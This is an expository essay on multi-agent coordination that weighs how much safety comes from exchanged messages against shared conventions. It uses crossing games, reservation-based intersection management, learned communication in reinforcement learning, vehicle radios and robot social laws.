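# Explicit Coordination and Implicit Convention as Sources of Safety Among AI Agents

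## Messages, conventions and what it means to ask how much each contributes

Two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. The drivers can avoid a collision by telling each other what they intend, or by both following a rule they already share, such as giving way to the car on the right, which requires no messages. Any agents that share a space or resource face the same choice, whether they are robots in a warehouse aisle, programs that edit one codebase or trading algorithms in one market. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including people, robots and software. Explicit coordination means avoiding conflict by exchanging messages during the interaction, such as reservations, warnings or agreements. A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. Both can keep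 agents from harming one another, but it is harder to say how much of the safety comes from each.

### The crossing game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents the meeting as a table. A driver who passes alone gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both enter, they crash and each loses 10. In each cell, the first number is for car A and the second is for car B.

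| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A enters** | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the drivers share no rule, exchange no message and must choose at the same time. If the other car enters with probability *q*, a driver who enters gains 1 with probability 1 − *q* and loses 10 with probability *q*, which comes to an expected payoff of

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*.

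Waiting always gives a payoff of 0, so a driver does better to enter when *q* is below 1/11 and to wait when it is above. If both drivers behave alike, the only stable arrangement is for each to enter with probability 1/11. Neither can then do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Out of every 121 meetings, on average, the cars crash in 1 (1/11 × 1/11), both drivers wait in 100, and one driver gets across in 20. Each driver's average payoff is 0, because the 10 gained from ten successful crossings is lost in the one crash.

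The game has two other equilibria, in which one car enters and the other waits. The pair would do far better in either, but the drivers need some way to know which of the two they are in.

Roth's lecture notes *NETS 412* (2017) analyze the same game with a payoff of −100 for a crash. Each driver then enters with probability 1/101, crashes fall to about 0.01% of meetings, and both cars stay still in about 98% of them. Making crashes worse therefore makes them rarer but increases delay. Any measure of safety among agents has to record delay as well as accidents, because agents can avoid collisions by never moving.

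"Yield to the right" prevents the crash by giving the two drivers different roles. Vlassis (2003), in *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI*, describes the procedure. Each driver separately lists the good equilibria (A enters and B waits, or B enters and A waits), ranks them by a scheme that both drivers know, and plays his part in the top-ranked one. If the scheme ranks the driver from the right first, and entering ahead of waiting, the car from the right enters and the other waits. One car passes at every meeting, and a driver who arrives from either side equally often gets an average payoff of 1/2, up from 0 without the convention.

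The rule works only if both drivers can see where the cars are relative to one another and the ordering covers the case. The ordering can fail when three cars arrive together at a T-junction in Germany, because each may have to wait for another. A car going straight on from the left arm must give way to a car coming up the stem, which is on its right. The car from the stem, if turning left, must give way to a car on the right arm. That car, if also turning left, must give way to the oncoming car from the left arm.

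A message is another way to prevent the crash. One driver announces "I will cross". A driver who hears this in time and believes it does best to wait, since he loses nothing by waiting and loses 10 by entering. Once the other waits, the speaker does best to enter, so the announcement is credible. This fails when both drivers announce at once. Vlassis gives a procedure that avoids this problem for groups of cooperating agents. The agents have a fixed order that all of them know. Each waits to hear the choices of those ahead of it, picks an action that fits, and broadcasts that action to those behind. The agents no longer have to predict what everyone else will do, but they still need to have agreed on who speaks first.

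A traffic light is a third way, and it works without either car sending a message. Roth treats the light as a device that correlates the drivers' actions. Half the time it shows green to A and red to B, and half the time the reverse. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green and will enter, so it is best to stop. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so it is best to go. This is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that every agent does best to follow the advice it receives, given that the rest follow theirs. Drivers who randomise separately cannot reproduce it. If each of them entered half the time, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings.

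A traffic light is a shared signal that works only among drivers who already share the convention that red means stop. Because the cars exchange nothing, the light belongs with conventions in any comparison of messages and conventions, although someone has to install it.

### Convention, focal point and common knowledge

David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. A regularity in how a group acts in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it; everyone expects everyone else to conform; everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do; and there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all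 to follow if at least all but one did. All of this must be common knowledge in the group. Driving on the right is the stock example, because no driver has a reason to switch sides alone, and driving on the left would have worked as well.

Lewis had in mind problems in which the parties mostly want the same thing, so the crossing game fits his conditions only loosely. Each driver would rather be the one who goes, and the driver who waits gets 0 whether or not the other car enters, so he has no reason to care whether the other conforms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with Chicken, a closely related game in which a player who refuses to yield does not want his opponent to do the same. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have proposed treating conventions as correlated equilibria instead. Their definition covers both the traffic light and the yielding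 rule, and it is more useful for agents whose interests partly conflict.

A norm is a convention or rule that other agents enforce by punishing or disapproving of breaches. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see someone act against everybody's preferences, including his own, will reproach or distrust him. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without sanctions. This is an ordinary possibility for machines. For example, two driving programs can both give way to the right even if neither has any code for responding when the other doesn't.

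Conventions usually have a history, but a focal point can coordinate people without one. A focal point is the option people pick when they cannot communicate, because it stands out and each expects the other to notice that it does. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they could not arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, though many other places would have been just as good.

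How much a focal point helps varies widely. When Schelling asked pairs to name heads or tails and match, 31 of 44 people said heads. At that rate, a random pair with one person from each side would have matched about 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. When he asked groups of three to put the letters A, B and C in the same order, most people wrote ABC. At the rates he found, a random trio would have agreed on that order more than half the time, compared with less than 3% by chance.

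Common knowledge connects these ideas. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses an example to distinguish this from mutual knowledge. Each student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while believing that nobody else does. If one of them announces it to the class, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and the fact becomes common knowledge at once. Private messages cannot create common knowledge if the channel may lose or delay them, a result that Vlassis takes from the computer scientist Ronald Fagin and colleagues.

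Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have both attacked the common knowledge condition in Lewis's account, and judging by the numbers in the table, drivers at a crossing can often manage with something weaker. The driver on the right should enter if he is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that the other will wait. The driver on the left should wait if he thinks there is even a 1/11 (about 9%) chance that the other will enter. A driver therefore needs much more shared understanding to go than to wait. If the loss from a crash were 100, the driver on the right would need to be over 99% sure. Either common knowledge or long experience of other drivers would give him that confidence.

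### Communication, convention and learning

Researchers on artificial agents have compared messages with conventions since 1996, when Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* examined how far methods for a single planning agent carry over to several. Boutilier divided the ways of coordinating agents into three: communication, in which agents tell one another what they will do; convention, which a designer may impose in advance; and learning, in which agents face the same problem repeatedly until their behaviour settles.

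Learning is a slightly odd member of this list because it describes where a pattern came from, whereas communication and convention describe what maintains the pattern when two agents meet. Agents that learn to coordinate end up with conventions, messages they have learned to use, or both. When agents meet, the comparison is therefore between communication and convention.

Much of the evidence comes from agents that learned their behavior. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. The policy can draw on everything the agent has seen and done so far or, in the simplest case, on the latest observation alone. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents together by trial, error and reward. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, Wittner (2026) reports that the most common arrangement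 gives agents access to global information during training and leaves each to act on its own afterwards. Agents trained this way can develop conventions that no one designed and that they never state.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners from a separate training run. The two can give very different results. At the crossing, suppose one run produces cars that give way to the right and another produces cars that give way to the left. In self-play, both sets coordinate perfectly. When a car from the first run meets a car from the second, the outcome depends on their positions. If the second car is on the first car's right, each gives way to the other and both wait. If the second car is on the left, neither gives way and they crash. If both positions are equally likely, half of all meetings end in a collision, about sixty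 times the rate for cars with no convention. Researchers study this problem in the fields of zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork.

### Turn signals, edging forward and marks left behind

Some behaviour is hard to classify as explicit or implicit. Markkula and colleagues, who study road traffic, offered a workable test in 2020. They define explicit communication as behaviour that signals something to another road user, or requests something, without affecting the signaller's own movement or perception. Hand gestures, the horn and vehicle lights are examples. Implicit communication also signals or requests something, but it affects the signaller's own movement or perception at the same time, as when a driver slows down to show that he will yield. Slowing down counts if an observer could read it that way, whether or not anyone can establish what the driver meant.

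A turn signal is a message by this test, because the driver can leave it off and take the same path. Its meaning rests on a convention, and some other lights have less settled meanings. In the studies that Markkula and colleagues collected, drivers flashed their headlights to show either that they would go first or that they would let someone else go first.

A car that edges into the junction, by contrast, takes up road and may give its driver a better view of the traffic, as well as showing others that the driver means to go. Edging forward does not count as explicit coordination, because one cannot remove the signal and keep the movement. Nor is it always a convention, because another driver may see the car approaching and work out where it will be in two seconds. An experimenter who switches off every message leaves this sort of inference in place, so it is present in every condition of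 the experiment, including the one that supposedly has neither messages nor conventions.

The same distinction applies to marks left in a shared environment. Wittner classes them all as implicit communication, by analogy with the pheromone trails of ants, because they use no dedicated channel. Doing without a channel saves bandwidth, but agents struggle to tell a deliberate mark from an ordinary by-product of someone's work. To judge what messages contribute, it seems better to ask what would happen if the mark were removed. Suppose a programming agent leaves a note in a file that reads "do not edit, work in progress". Deleting the note would change nothing in the agent's own work, so the note is a message, though a delayed one. A half-finished function in the same file keeps other agents away just as well, but deleting it would remove part of the work, so it belongs with edging forward.

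Much coordination is hard to classify as either message or convention. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* cites a study in which drivers on German motorways kept a spoken diary of lane changes. Of the communication they described, 13% relied on explicit cues such as indicators, 42% on implicit cues (chiefly how a car moved), and 45% on context such as the spacing of vehicles. These figures count what drivers mentioned, which may not match what kept them safe. For example, if using an indicator prevented one crash in a thousand lane changes, that benefit would barely show up in the diaries.

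Conventions on the road, like messages, are messy. In another German study that Lee and Domeyer cite, road users at unsignalled junctions were more likely to give up their legal priority when they were turning right, when they had arrived later, or when the other party was already near the centre of the road. The convention that drivers follow therefore differs from the highway code, and a car programmed with the written rule may not follow the one in use.

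### Making "how much" precise

Switching off messages and counting the extra accidents gives a measure of their contribution that depends on what else was protecting the agents at the time. A proper comparison needs four conditions: neither mechanism, conventions alone, messages alone, and both. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Accidents per 1,000 meetings |
|---|---|
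| Neither | 20 |
| Conventions only | 4 |
| Messages only | 5 |
| Both | 1 |

When agents have both messages and conventions, removing messages raises accidents from 1 to 4, so messages appear to prevent 3. When agents have only messages, removing them raises accidents from 5 to 20, so messages appear to prevent 15. By the same reasoning, conventions appear to prevent 4 or 16. All four numbers are correct, and they differ because the two mechanisms overlap. Messages alone prevent 15 accidents and conventions alone prevent 16, a total of 31, but together they prevent only 19 because 12 accidents are counted twice, as either mechanism would have prevented them on its own.

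If each needs a single figure, the fairest is its average contribution over the two orders in which they could be introduced. Messages then get (15 + 3) / 2 = 9 and conventions (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, which add up to the 19 accidents prevented. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture. It works well for dividing credit but badly for guiding decisions, because the effect of adding messages depends on what is already in place and is never the average of 9. For an engineer deciding whether to add radios to a fleet with good conventions, the relevant figure is 3, and for one starting from nothing it is 15.

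Conventions can also make messages more useful rather than less. If messages are useless to agents with no shared way of reading them, the third row of the table might be 20, and messages would then contribute nothing alone and 3 alongside conventions. In Lewis's work on signalling games, the meaning of a signal is itself a convention, so a pure "messages only" condition may not be possible.

Experimenters who fill in such a table also have to state how they removed a mechanism. Cutting the radio link of agents that trained with one shows how much those agents rely on it. Training new agents without a link shows how well agents can do without it, and this method will often find a smaller drop in safety because the new agents may develop conventions that compensate. Two studies that use different methods therefore measure different things, even if both describe the result as the value of communication.

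The table also assumes a settled group whose members all want to avoid accidents. Most of the dispute over safety is about groups that don't meet those conditions, so the comparison needs two further tests. One adds a newcomer, an agent that has not trained with the group or been set up for it, and fills in all four rows again. A car that gives way to the left, arriving in a town that gives way to the right, could make "conventions only" the most dangerous row. Messages might prevent an accident, but only if the town's cars can understand them.

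The other test is to add a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with the safety of the group. Two kinds could appear in the crossing game. A merely selfish driver announces "I will cross" at every junction, so the others wait and he always goes first, but nobody is hurt. A driver who wants a crash can signal "after you" and then enter, and this works because the honest driver believes the signal. No one with the payoffs in the table would do this, since he would lose 10 in the crash as well. The driver who wants a crash could do much the same without a message, by learning that everyone here gives way to the right and then not giving way when he comes from the left.

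## The case for exchanged messages

A driver waiting behind a parked lorry can't see the car approaching from his right. He may know the local rule about giving way, but he can't apply it until he knows the other car is there. A radio message from that car would tell him, and it could add things that no camera picks up, such as where the car will turn and how hard it can brake. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent's partial view of the situation as a central reason for agents to communicate, since they can put together a fuller picture by exchanging information.

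Messages can also settle cases that a convention leaves open. At the German T-junction described earlier, three cars can each owe priority to another, and one driver can end the deadlock by waving another through. Lawmakers could add a rule for that case, but drivers can also wave in cases that lawmakers did not foresee.

Messages also leave a record. When two cars that rely on an unwritten rule collide, an investigator has to infer what each driver expected from how the cars moved. A log of requests and answers shows which car had permission to be where. This advantage applies mainly to messages that engineers design. Agents that learn their own messages often exchange strings of numbers, which Chen and colleagues describe as difficult to interpret or verify, so investigators may be unable to read the log.

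### Reserving a path through a junction

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a junction that driverless cars cross by reservation. A computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, handles requests in the order they arrive.

1. An approaching car sends a request that gives its expected time and speed of arrival, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it will turn.
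2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each moment. It adds a margin in case the car runs slightly early, late or off line.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles for the same moment, the path fails. The manager tries one path in which the car accelerates as hard as it can and another in which it keeps a steady speed. If either works, it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation with the entry time, the exit lane and the acceleration that the car must follow. If neither works, it sends a rejection.
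4. A car with no confirmation may not enter. It slows down and asks again, after a pause of up to half a second that stops distant cars from flooding the manager with requests.
5. A car that can't keep its slot cancels it. A car that has crossed reports that it is done, and the manager clears the reservation.

In simulation, the reservation system nearly eliminated waiting. Dresner and Stone measured delay as the extra travel time the junction causes. With three lanes in each direction and a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, average delay rose to about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. It was never more than a second above the theoretical minimum, which they found by letting the simulated cars drive through one another. An earlier simulation, with one lane in each direction, compared the system using a grid of only two by two tiles with traffic lights on cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. At the heaviest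 traffic, about one car a second, all the traffic lights were over capacity, while the reservation system added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

These results concern delay rather than collisions. Dresner and Stone say that traffic lights and stop signs already meet every requirement on their list, including safety, except efficiency. They are therefore comparing messages with a good convention that has a shared signal, and they find that messages can provide the same safety with far less waiting. The messages did introduce a new way for traffic to get stuck. An early version made each car hold a constant speed through the junction, so a slow car occupied its tiles for longer and slowed the next car. In heavy traffic, the junction eventually jammed. Letting cars accelerate inside the junction fixed this.

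Human drivers can't send requests, so Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them. The manager treats every tile that a car could reach from a lane with a green light as occupied, whether or not a car is there. A driverless car facing a red light can still cross on a reservation if its path avoids those tiles. The junction thus has to keep some space empty because it can't exchange messages with every driver. When half the drivers were human, the human drivers waited no longer than at ordinary lights, and driverless cars waited slightly less. When only 5% were human, the junction could give a green light to one lane at a time, which cut the average delay sharply. The remaining human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights, except in heavy traffic.

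The manager is convenient but not essential. In *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the same researchers found that cars negotiating directly with one another gained many of the same benefits in low to moderate traffic. *LIDSA* (2026) reviews later systems, including some with formal safety guarantees and others that coordinate whole networks of junctions. It also fairly criticizes reservation systems for having no built-in way to weigh one car's purpose or urgency against another's. Dresner and Stone did give priority to ambulances, but only by adding a special field to the request.

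### What free messages do to planning

Messages can also make it much easier to work out what a group should do. In the standard model of this problem, a team of agents shares one goal, but each agent sees only part of the world and acts on what it has seen so far. A planner writes every agent's policy in advance to maximize the team's expected reward. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that with two or more agents, no method can solve every case of this problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

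Planning for several agents is difficult when each doesn't know what the others have seen. Suppose two warehouse robots each see only their own aisle. What robot A should do when its aisle is clear depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen. The planner has to choose A's action to suit all of B's possible situations, and B's actions to suit all of A's, so it can't choose any of these actions separately. If the robots tell each other everything they see, the planner can choose the best pair of actions for each combination of observations separately. Both robots then look up the combination they have observed, and each carries out its own action.

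*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves that when sending messages carries no penalty, a team can never do better than to share every observation. An agent that knows everything the team has observed can work out what it would have done if its teammates had kept quiet or lied, so a fully informed team can copy any plan that a less informed one could follow. The planner can then treat the team as a single agent that sees everything the members see and chooses all their actions. The table shows how hard planning is in the worst case for each setting.

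| What the agents can see | Without messages | With free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole situation | P | P |
| They see the whole situation only between them | NEXP-complete (three or more agents) | P |
| They see only part of it even between them | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| None of them sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Problems in P have fast solutions, meaning that the time needed grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems probably have no fast solution, and NEXP-complete problems certainly have none. Messages make no difference to planning in the top row, where everyone already knows everything, or in the bottom row, where nobody has anything to report. In the rows between, free messages reduce the team's problem to that of a single planner.

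Agents can still follow conventions in the table's "without messages" case, because the planner writes all their policies together. It can build in any rule about giving way, and even signals that agents send through their movements. The theorem shows that finding the best such arrangement can be extremely hard, but a simple, easily found rule may still be good enough. Pynadath and Tambe also assume that every message arrives instantly and without error, and that all the agents know this. Each message therefore becomes common knowledge as soon as an agent sends it, which real channels can't guarantee.

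### Learned messages at the traffic junction

Researchers can test the value of messages by training some agents with a channel and others without one. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) makes this comparison in a simulated task called traffic junction, which later researchers have used widely. Up to ten cars cross a grid on fixed routes, and at each step a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. The cars lose 10 points for each collision and a small amount for time spent on the road, and a run of 40 steps fails if any cars collide. Each car sees only the cells next to it. In CommNet, the system the paper introduces, each car also sends a list of numbers and receives the average of what the others sent. The researchers don't assign meanings to these numbers, so the cars learn a code as they learn to drive.

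| Version of the task | Runs with a collision, no messages | Runs with a collision, CommNet |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-way roads | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| One four-way junction | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Four connected junctions | 26.9% | 22.5% |

The rows use different types of neural network, so the useful comparison is across each row. The cars without messages trained without them from the start and could develop their own conventions, so each row roughly compares conventions alone with conventions plus messages. In the first two rows, messages removed most of the remaining failures. Messages helped more as vision got worse, and cars that could see no other cars still got through without a collision in 90% of runs. On the four connected junctions, however, the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs.

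The weak result may have come from CommNet averaging all messages into one signal. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) let each car attach a label to its message describing whom it concerned, in effect "cars heading east", and let each receiver give more weight to messages whose labels matched its situation. On the hard version of the task, 74.1% of runs succeeded without messages, 78.9% with CommNet, and 97.1% with TarMAC when cars exchanged two rounds of messages before each move. Wittner also found across the literature that agents that broadcast to everyone consistently beat agents that don't communicate. Agents that signal only through their actions often do worse than agents that can send messages, because the best action for the task may not be the best signal.

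*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation* (Li, Lou and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports that agents that build a shared understanding without messages do much worse when each agent sees very little. In its clearest example, three agents move along corridors of different lengths, and each sees only its own position. They score only if all three reach the end at the same step. Agents without a channel did badly, including those that used a method designed to infer a common view from local observations. The paper's own system did well with few messages. In the illustrated run, its agents moved silently until they were near the end, then communicated to time the last step.

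This task doesn't show that messages are necessary, though. The longest corridor has ten positions and all the agents start at the same moment, so a convention of "arrive on step ten" would solve it. Each agent could count its distance from the end and wait for the right number of steps before setting off. The training methods without messages failed to find such a convention, which is a practical but weaker argument for messages. More messages weren't always better either. In battles from the video game StarCraft, where agents could see some of their teammates, Li and colleagues found that sending everything to everyone could distract the agents and make them perform worse.

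### Radios on real roads

Governments have considered giving ordinary cars this kind of channel. Vehicle-to-vehicle radio broadcasts a car's position, speed and heading several times a second, so that a nearby car can warn its driver about one the driver can't see. In 2014 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated the effect of two such warnings, one for cars crossing at a junction and one for left turns across oncoming traffic. It estimated that once the whole fleet had the radios, these warnings would prevent between 25,000 and 592,000 crashes and save between 49 and 1,083 lives a year. The top of each range is more than twenty times the bottom, so the estimate is much stronger evidence that the radios would help than it is for any particular figure.

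The agency proposed in January 2017 to require the radios in new cars, and withdrew the proposal in November 2023. By then the Federal Communications Commission had reassigned more than half of the road-safety radio band to other uses, and the industry was moving from the original technology to one based on mobile phone networks. A Department of Transportation plan from August 2024 relies on voluntary adoption instead. Its first milestone is to equip 20% of the national highway system by 2028, and its goal is to equip all of it by 2036.

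A mandate matters more for this technology than for most because a warning needs two equipped cars. If 10% of cars have the radio and traffic mixes at random, both cars have one in only 1% of meetings. If half of cars have it, the figure is 25%. A reservation system avoids this problem because each car communicates with the junction, so even the first driverless car can use it.

### The coordinated attack problem

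The main theoretical objection to relying on messages is that they can get lost. In the two generals problem, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messengers. General A sends a message to attack at dawn, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, so he wants a confirmation. General B sends one, but he doesn't know whether it arrived either, so he wants a confirmation too, and so on.

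No number of confirmations can make a joint attack by two generals perfectly safe if their messages can be lost. Suppose a procedure guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and that it sometimes leads both to attack. Among the cases in which they attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last of these couldn't tell if it had been lost, so he would attack anyway. The other general would then have to attack too, or the guarantee would fail. But then both would attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of case. The only exception is a procedure under which they attack even if no message arrives. Messages over an unreliable channel therefore can't produce the common knowledge that a perfectly safe joint attack requires.

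The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows that the problem can remain even when messages almost always arrive. In a version with the generals, only A knows whether the enemy is weak or strong, and beforehand the two are equally likely. A joint attack on a weak enemy gains each general 1, while a general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 10. Staying in camp gives 0. If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically emails B's, and the two computers keep replying to each other until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so an exchange averages about a hundred messages. Each general sees how many messages his own computer sent and then decides whether to attack.

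If B receives nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so B stays in camp. If A's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message was lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply was lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that B received nothing and will stay is therefore 50.25%. The possible gain and loss are the same as in the crossing game, so A should attack only if he is more than 10/11 sure that B will, and he stays too. If B's computer sent one reply and heard no more, B faces the same odds that A never got the reply, so B also stays. The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. Even after a hundred, neither general attacks, although both know that the enemy is weak and that the other knows it.

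A single email with no confirmations would work better. A would be 99% sure it had arrived, which is enough for him to attack, and B would attack on receiving it. Confirmations do harm because each one gives the generals a new reason to doubt. Designers can also commit agents in advance to attack on the first message and ignore any silence that follows. When the enemy is weak, A then gains 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 on average, far better than never attacking.

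### Safe defaults and lost messages

The usual reply to the objection is that agents rarely need certainty. In the crossing game, a driver should enter if he is at least 10/11 sure that the other will wait. Suppose the radio loses 30% of messages. If he broadcasts "I will cross" twice and the losses are independent, both copies fail to arrive 9% of the time, just under the 1/11 chance he can accept. If a crash had a payoff of −100 instead of −10, he would need four copies. But losses often aren't independent, since a building that blocks the first copy will probably block the others.

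A better reply is to design the exchange so that a lost message causes only delay. The two generals have a problem because they must act at the same time. At a reserved junction only the car has to act, and the manager keeps everyone else out of its path before sending the confirmation, so the manager doesn't need to know whether the message arrived. If the request is lost, no confirmation comes and the car stays out. If the confirmation is lost, the reserved tiles stay empty while the car asks again. Dresner and Stone's rules have each sender make the safer assumption, which is that a request was lost and that a confirmation arrived. A lost message therefore can't cause a collision as long as the cars follow the protocol.

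This works because a car outside the junction can safely stop. A car already inside may not be able to, and Dresner and Stone tested that case by making a car break down in the middle. Driverless cars in their system normally ignore other cars that their sensors detect inside the junction, because planned near misses look like collisions. If the manager kept granting reservations, an average of 91 cars crashed at a junction with six lanes in each direction. When it stopped granting them, the average fell to 3.2. An emergency broadcast that reached every car lowered it to 1.8, and one that reached only a fifth of them barely helped. The safe default thus prevented most of the crashes, though the system needed it partly because the cars ignored what their own sensors detected. The simulation assumed that the manager learns of a crash immediately. With a five-second delay, about as many cars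 crashed as when no car received the broadcast.

Learned messages have no such default. In *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, Kontogiorgis and Bouroche trained four systems, including CommNet and TarMAC, on the easiest version of the traffic junction with perfect messages, then tested them with faults that were absent from training. CommNet's results were as follows.

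| Fault | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Strongest random noise added to messages | 99.4% |
| 40% chance of losing each part of a message | 98.9% |
| 30% chance of losing whole messages | 95.2% |
| 60% chance of losing whole messages | 92.1% |

The fall from 99.8% to 95.2% means that runs with a collision became about twenty times as common, rising from 0.23% to 4.8%. Noise did little damage, so the cars could cope much better with garbled messages than with missing ones. When Kontogiorgis and Bouroche combined partial and whole message losses at a low rate, IC3Net, in which cars learn when to stay silent, fell only from 99.6% to 98.9%, while another system, GA-Comm, fell from 99.7% to 90.7%. TarMAC scored only 91.4% even with perfect messages and stayed at that level, so it may have relied on them less. These results come from one training run per system, and the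 study did not test delayed messages or harder junctions. It also covered only accidental faults, and an attacker who chooses which messages to block or forge could do more harm.

One likely reason for the damage is that CommNet cars treated a lost warning as a sign that the way was clear and drove on. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined CommNet's messages, most were close to zero, as if the cars sent a signal only when they had something to report. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche simulated a lost message by replacing it with zeros, which may have made it look like one of these routine messages. At a reserved junction, by contrast, a car that receives no message stops. Training with lost messages might teach learned systems to be more careful, but an engineer who writes the protocol can require that caution from the start.

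## The case for conventions without messages

Agents that exchange no messages can't be harmed by lost ones. Cars that all keep to the right can pass one another without using bandwidth or a channel that an attacker could jam. The rule also takes effect immediately, whereas in Dresner and Stone's system a car whose request fails may wait up to half a second before sending another. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

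A convention also works for any number of agents. Keeping to the right is no harder among 150 cars than between two. If every pair had to reach an agreement instead, 150 cars would need 11,175 agreements, and one more car would add another 150.

Before agents can rely on a convention, someone has to design the rule and give it to every agent, or train the agents together until they develop one. Even when agents send no messages, an attacker can still blind a car's sensors or tamper with a shared signal such as a traffic light.

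### Social laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) argued for conventions that designers set in advance, which they called social laws. They had in mind a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, where members of the department would each program their own. If one programmer controlled all the robots, that person would have to reprogram every one of them whenever a robot joined or left. If everyone programmed freely, the robots would have to resolve conflicts as they arose, by appealing to a central controller or by negotiating. With enough robots, the appeals would overwhelm the controller, or the robots would be negotiating at every step. A law that each robot keeps to the right of the path prevents all head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. Shoham and Tennenholtz accepted that both are useful,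 but wanted laws under which they would rarely be needed.

Their main example is a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse, and fewer robots than rows. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Robots receive new destinations at random times. In the first version they have no sensors, so no robot knows where the others are. The law requires every robot to move at every step around a single loop. The robots go left along even-numbered rows and right along odd-numbered ones, work their way down the grid, and return to the top by the last column.

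Under this law robots never collide, and each one reaches any destination within a number of steps proportional to *n*². This is because every robot advances one cell per step along the same loop, so robots that start in different cells keep the same gaps between them, and a full circuit takes each robot through every cell. But a robot may have to travel a long way to reach a nearby cell. On a 10 by 10 grid, it needs 99 steps to reach the cell directly behind it.

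A second law, for robots that can detect others in the cells around them, does better. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that simple rules such as giving way to the right soon lead to deadlock, as they do at the German T-junction. Their law lays a coarser grid of main routes over the original one. Traffic on the main routes is one-way, in directions that alternate from one row or column to the next. At a junction the first robot to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Further rules cover the blocks between the main routes. Robots still never collide, and they can now plan routes close to the best available. Detecting only nearby robots is thus enough to reduce delay on the grid, as messages did at Dresner and Stone's junction.

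Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked how hard it is for a computer to find a useful law. The problem is NP-complete in their general model, though they identify conditions under which it can be solved quickly. A designer has to solve it only once, before the agents start, and can often write a law by hand instead, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for the grid.

The guarantees hold only if every robot obeys. On the loop, a robot that stops will be hit by the one behind it, which can't see it and isn't allowed to stop. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that the theory assumes obedience, and that it may be irrational for agents built by different designers to follow some laws.

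### How seldom people signal on the road

People on the road already coordinate mostly without explicit messages. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues had observers record 701 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely honked or flashed their headlights, and neither drivers nor pedestrians made many hand gestures. This was true at every site, even though the researchers had picked sites where they expected road users to communicate. The researchers also questioned some of the pedestrians afterwards, and the answers suggested that people decide when to cross more by how the vehicle moves than by signals from its driver.

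Adding signals doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on lights and sounds that driverless cars might use to signal to pedestrians. People rated the same combination, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best signal both that the car was giving way and that it was about to move. A pedestrian who guessed the wrong meaning would be in more danger than one who saw no signal and watched the car.

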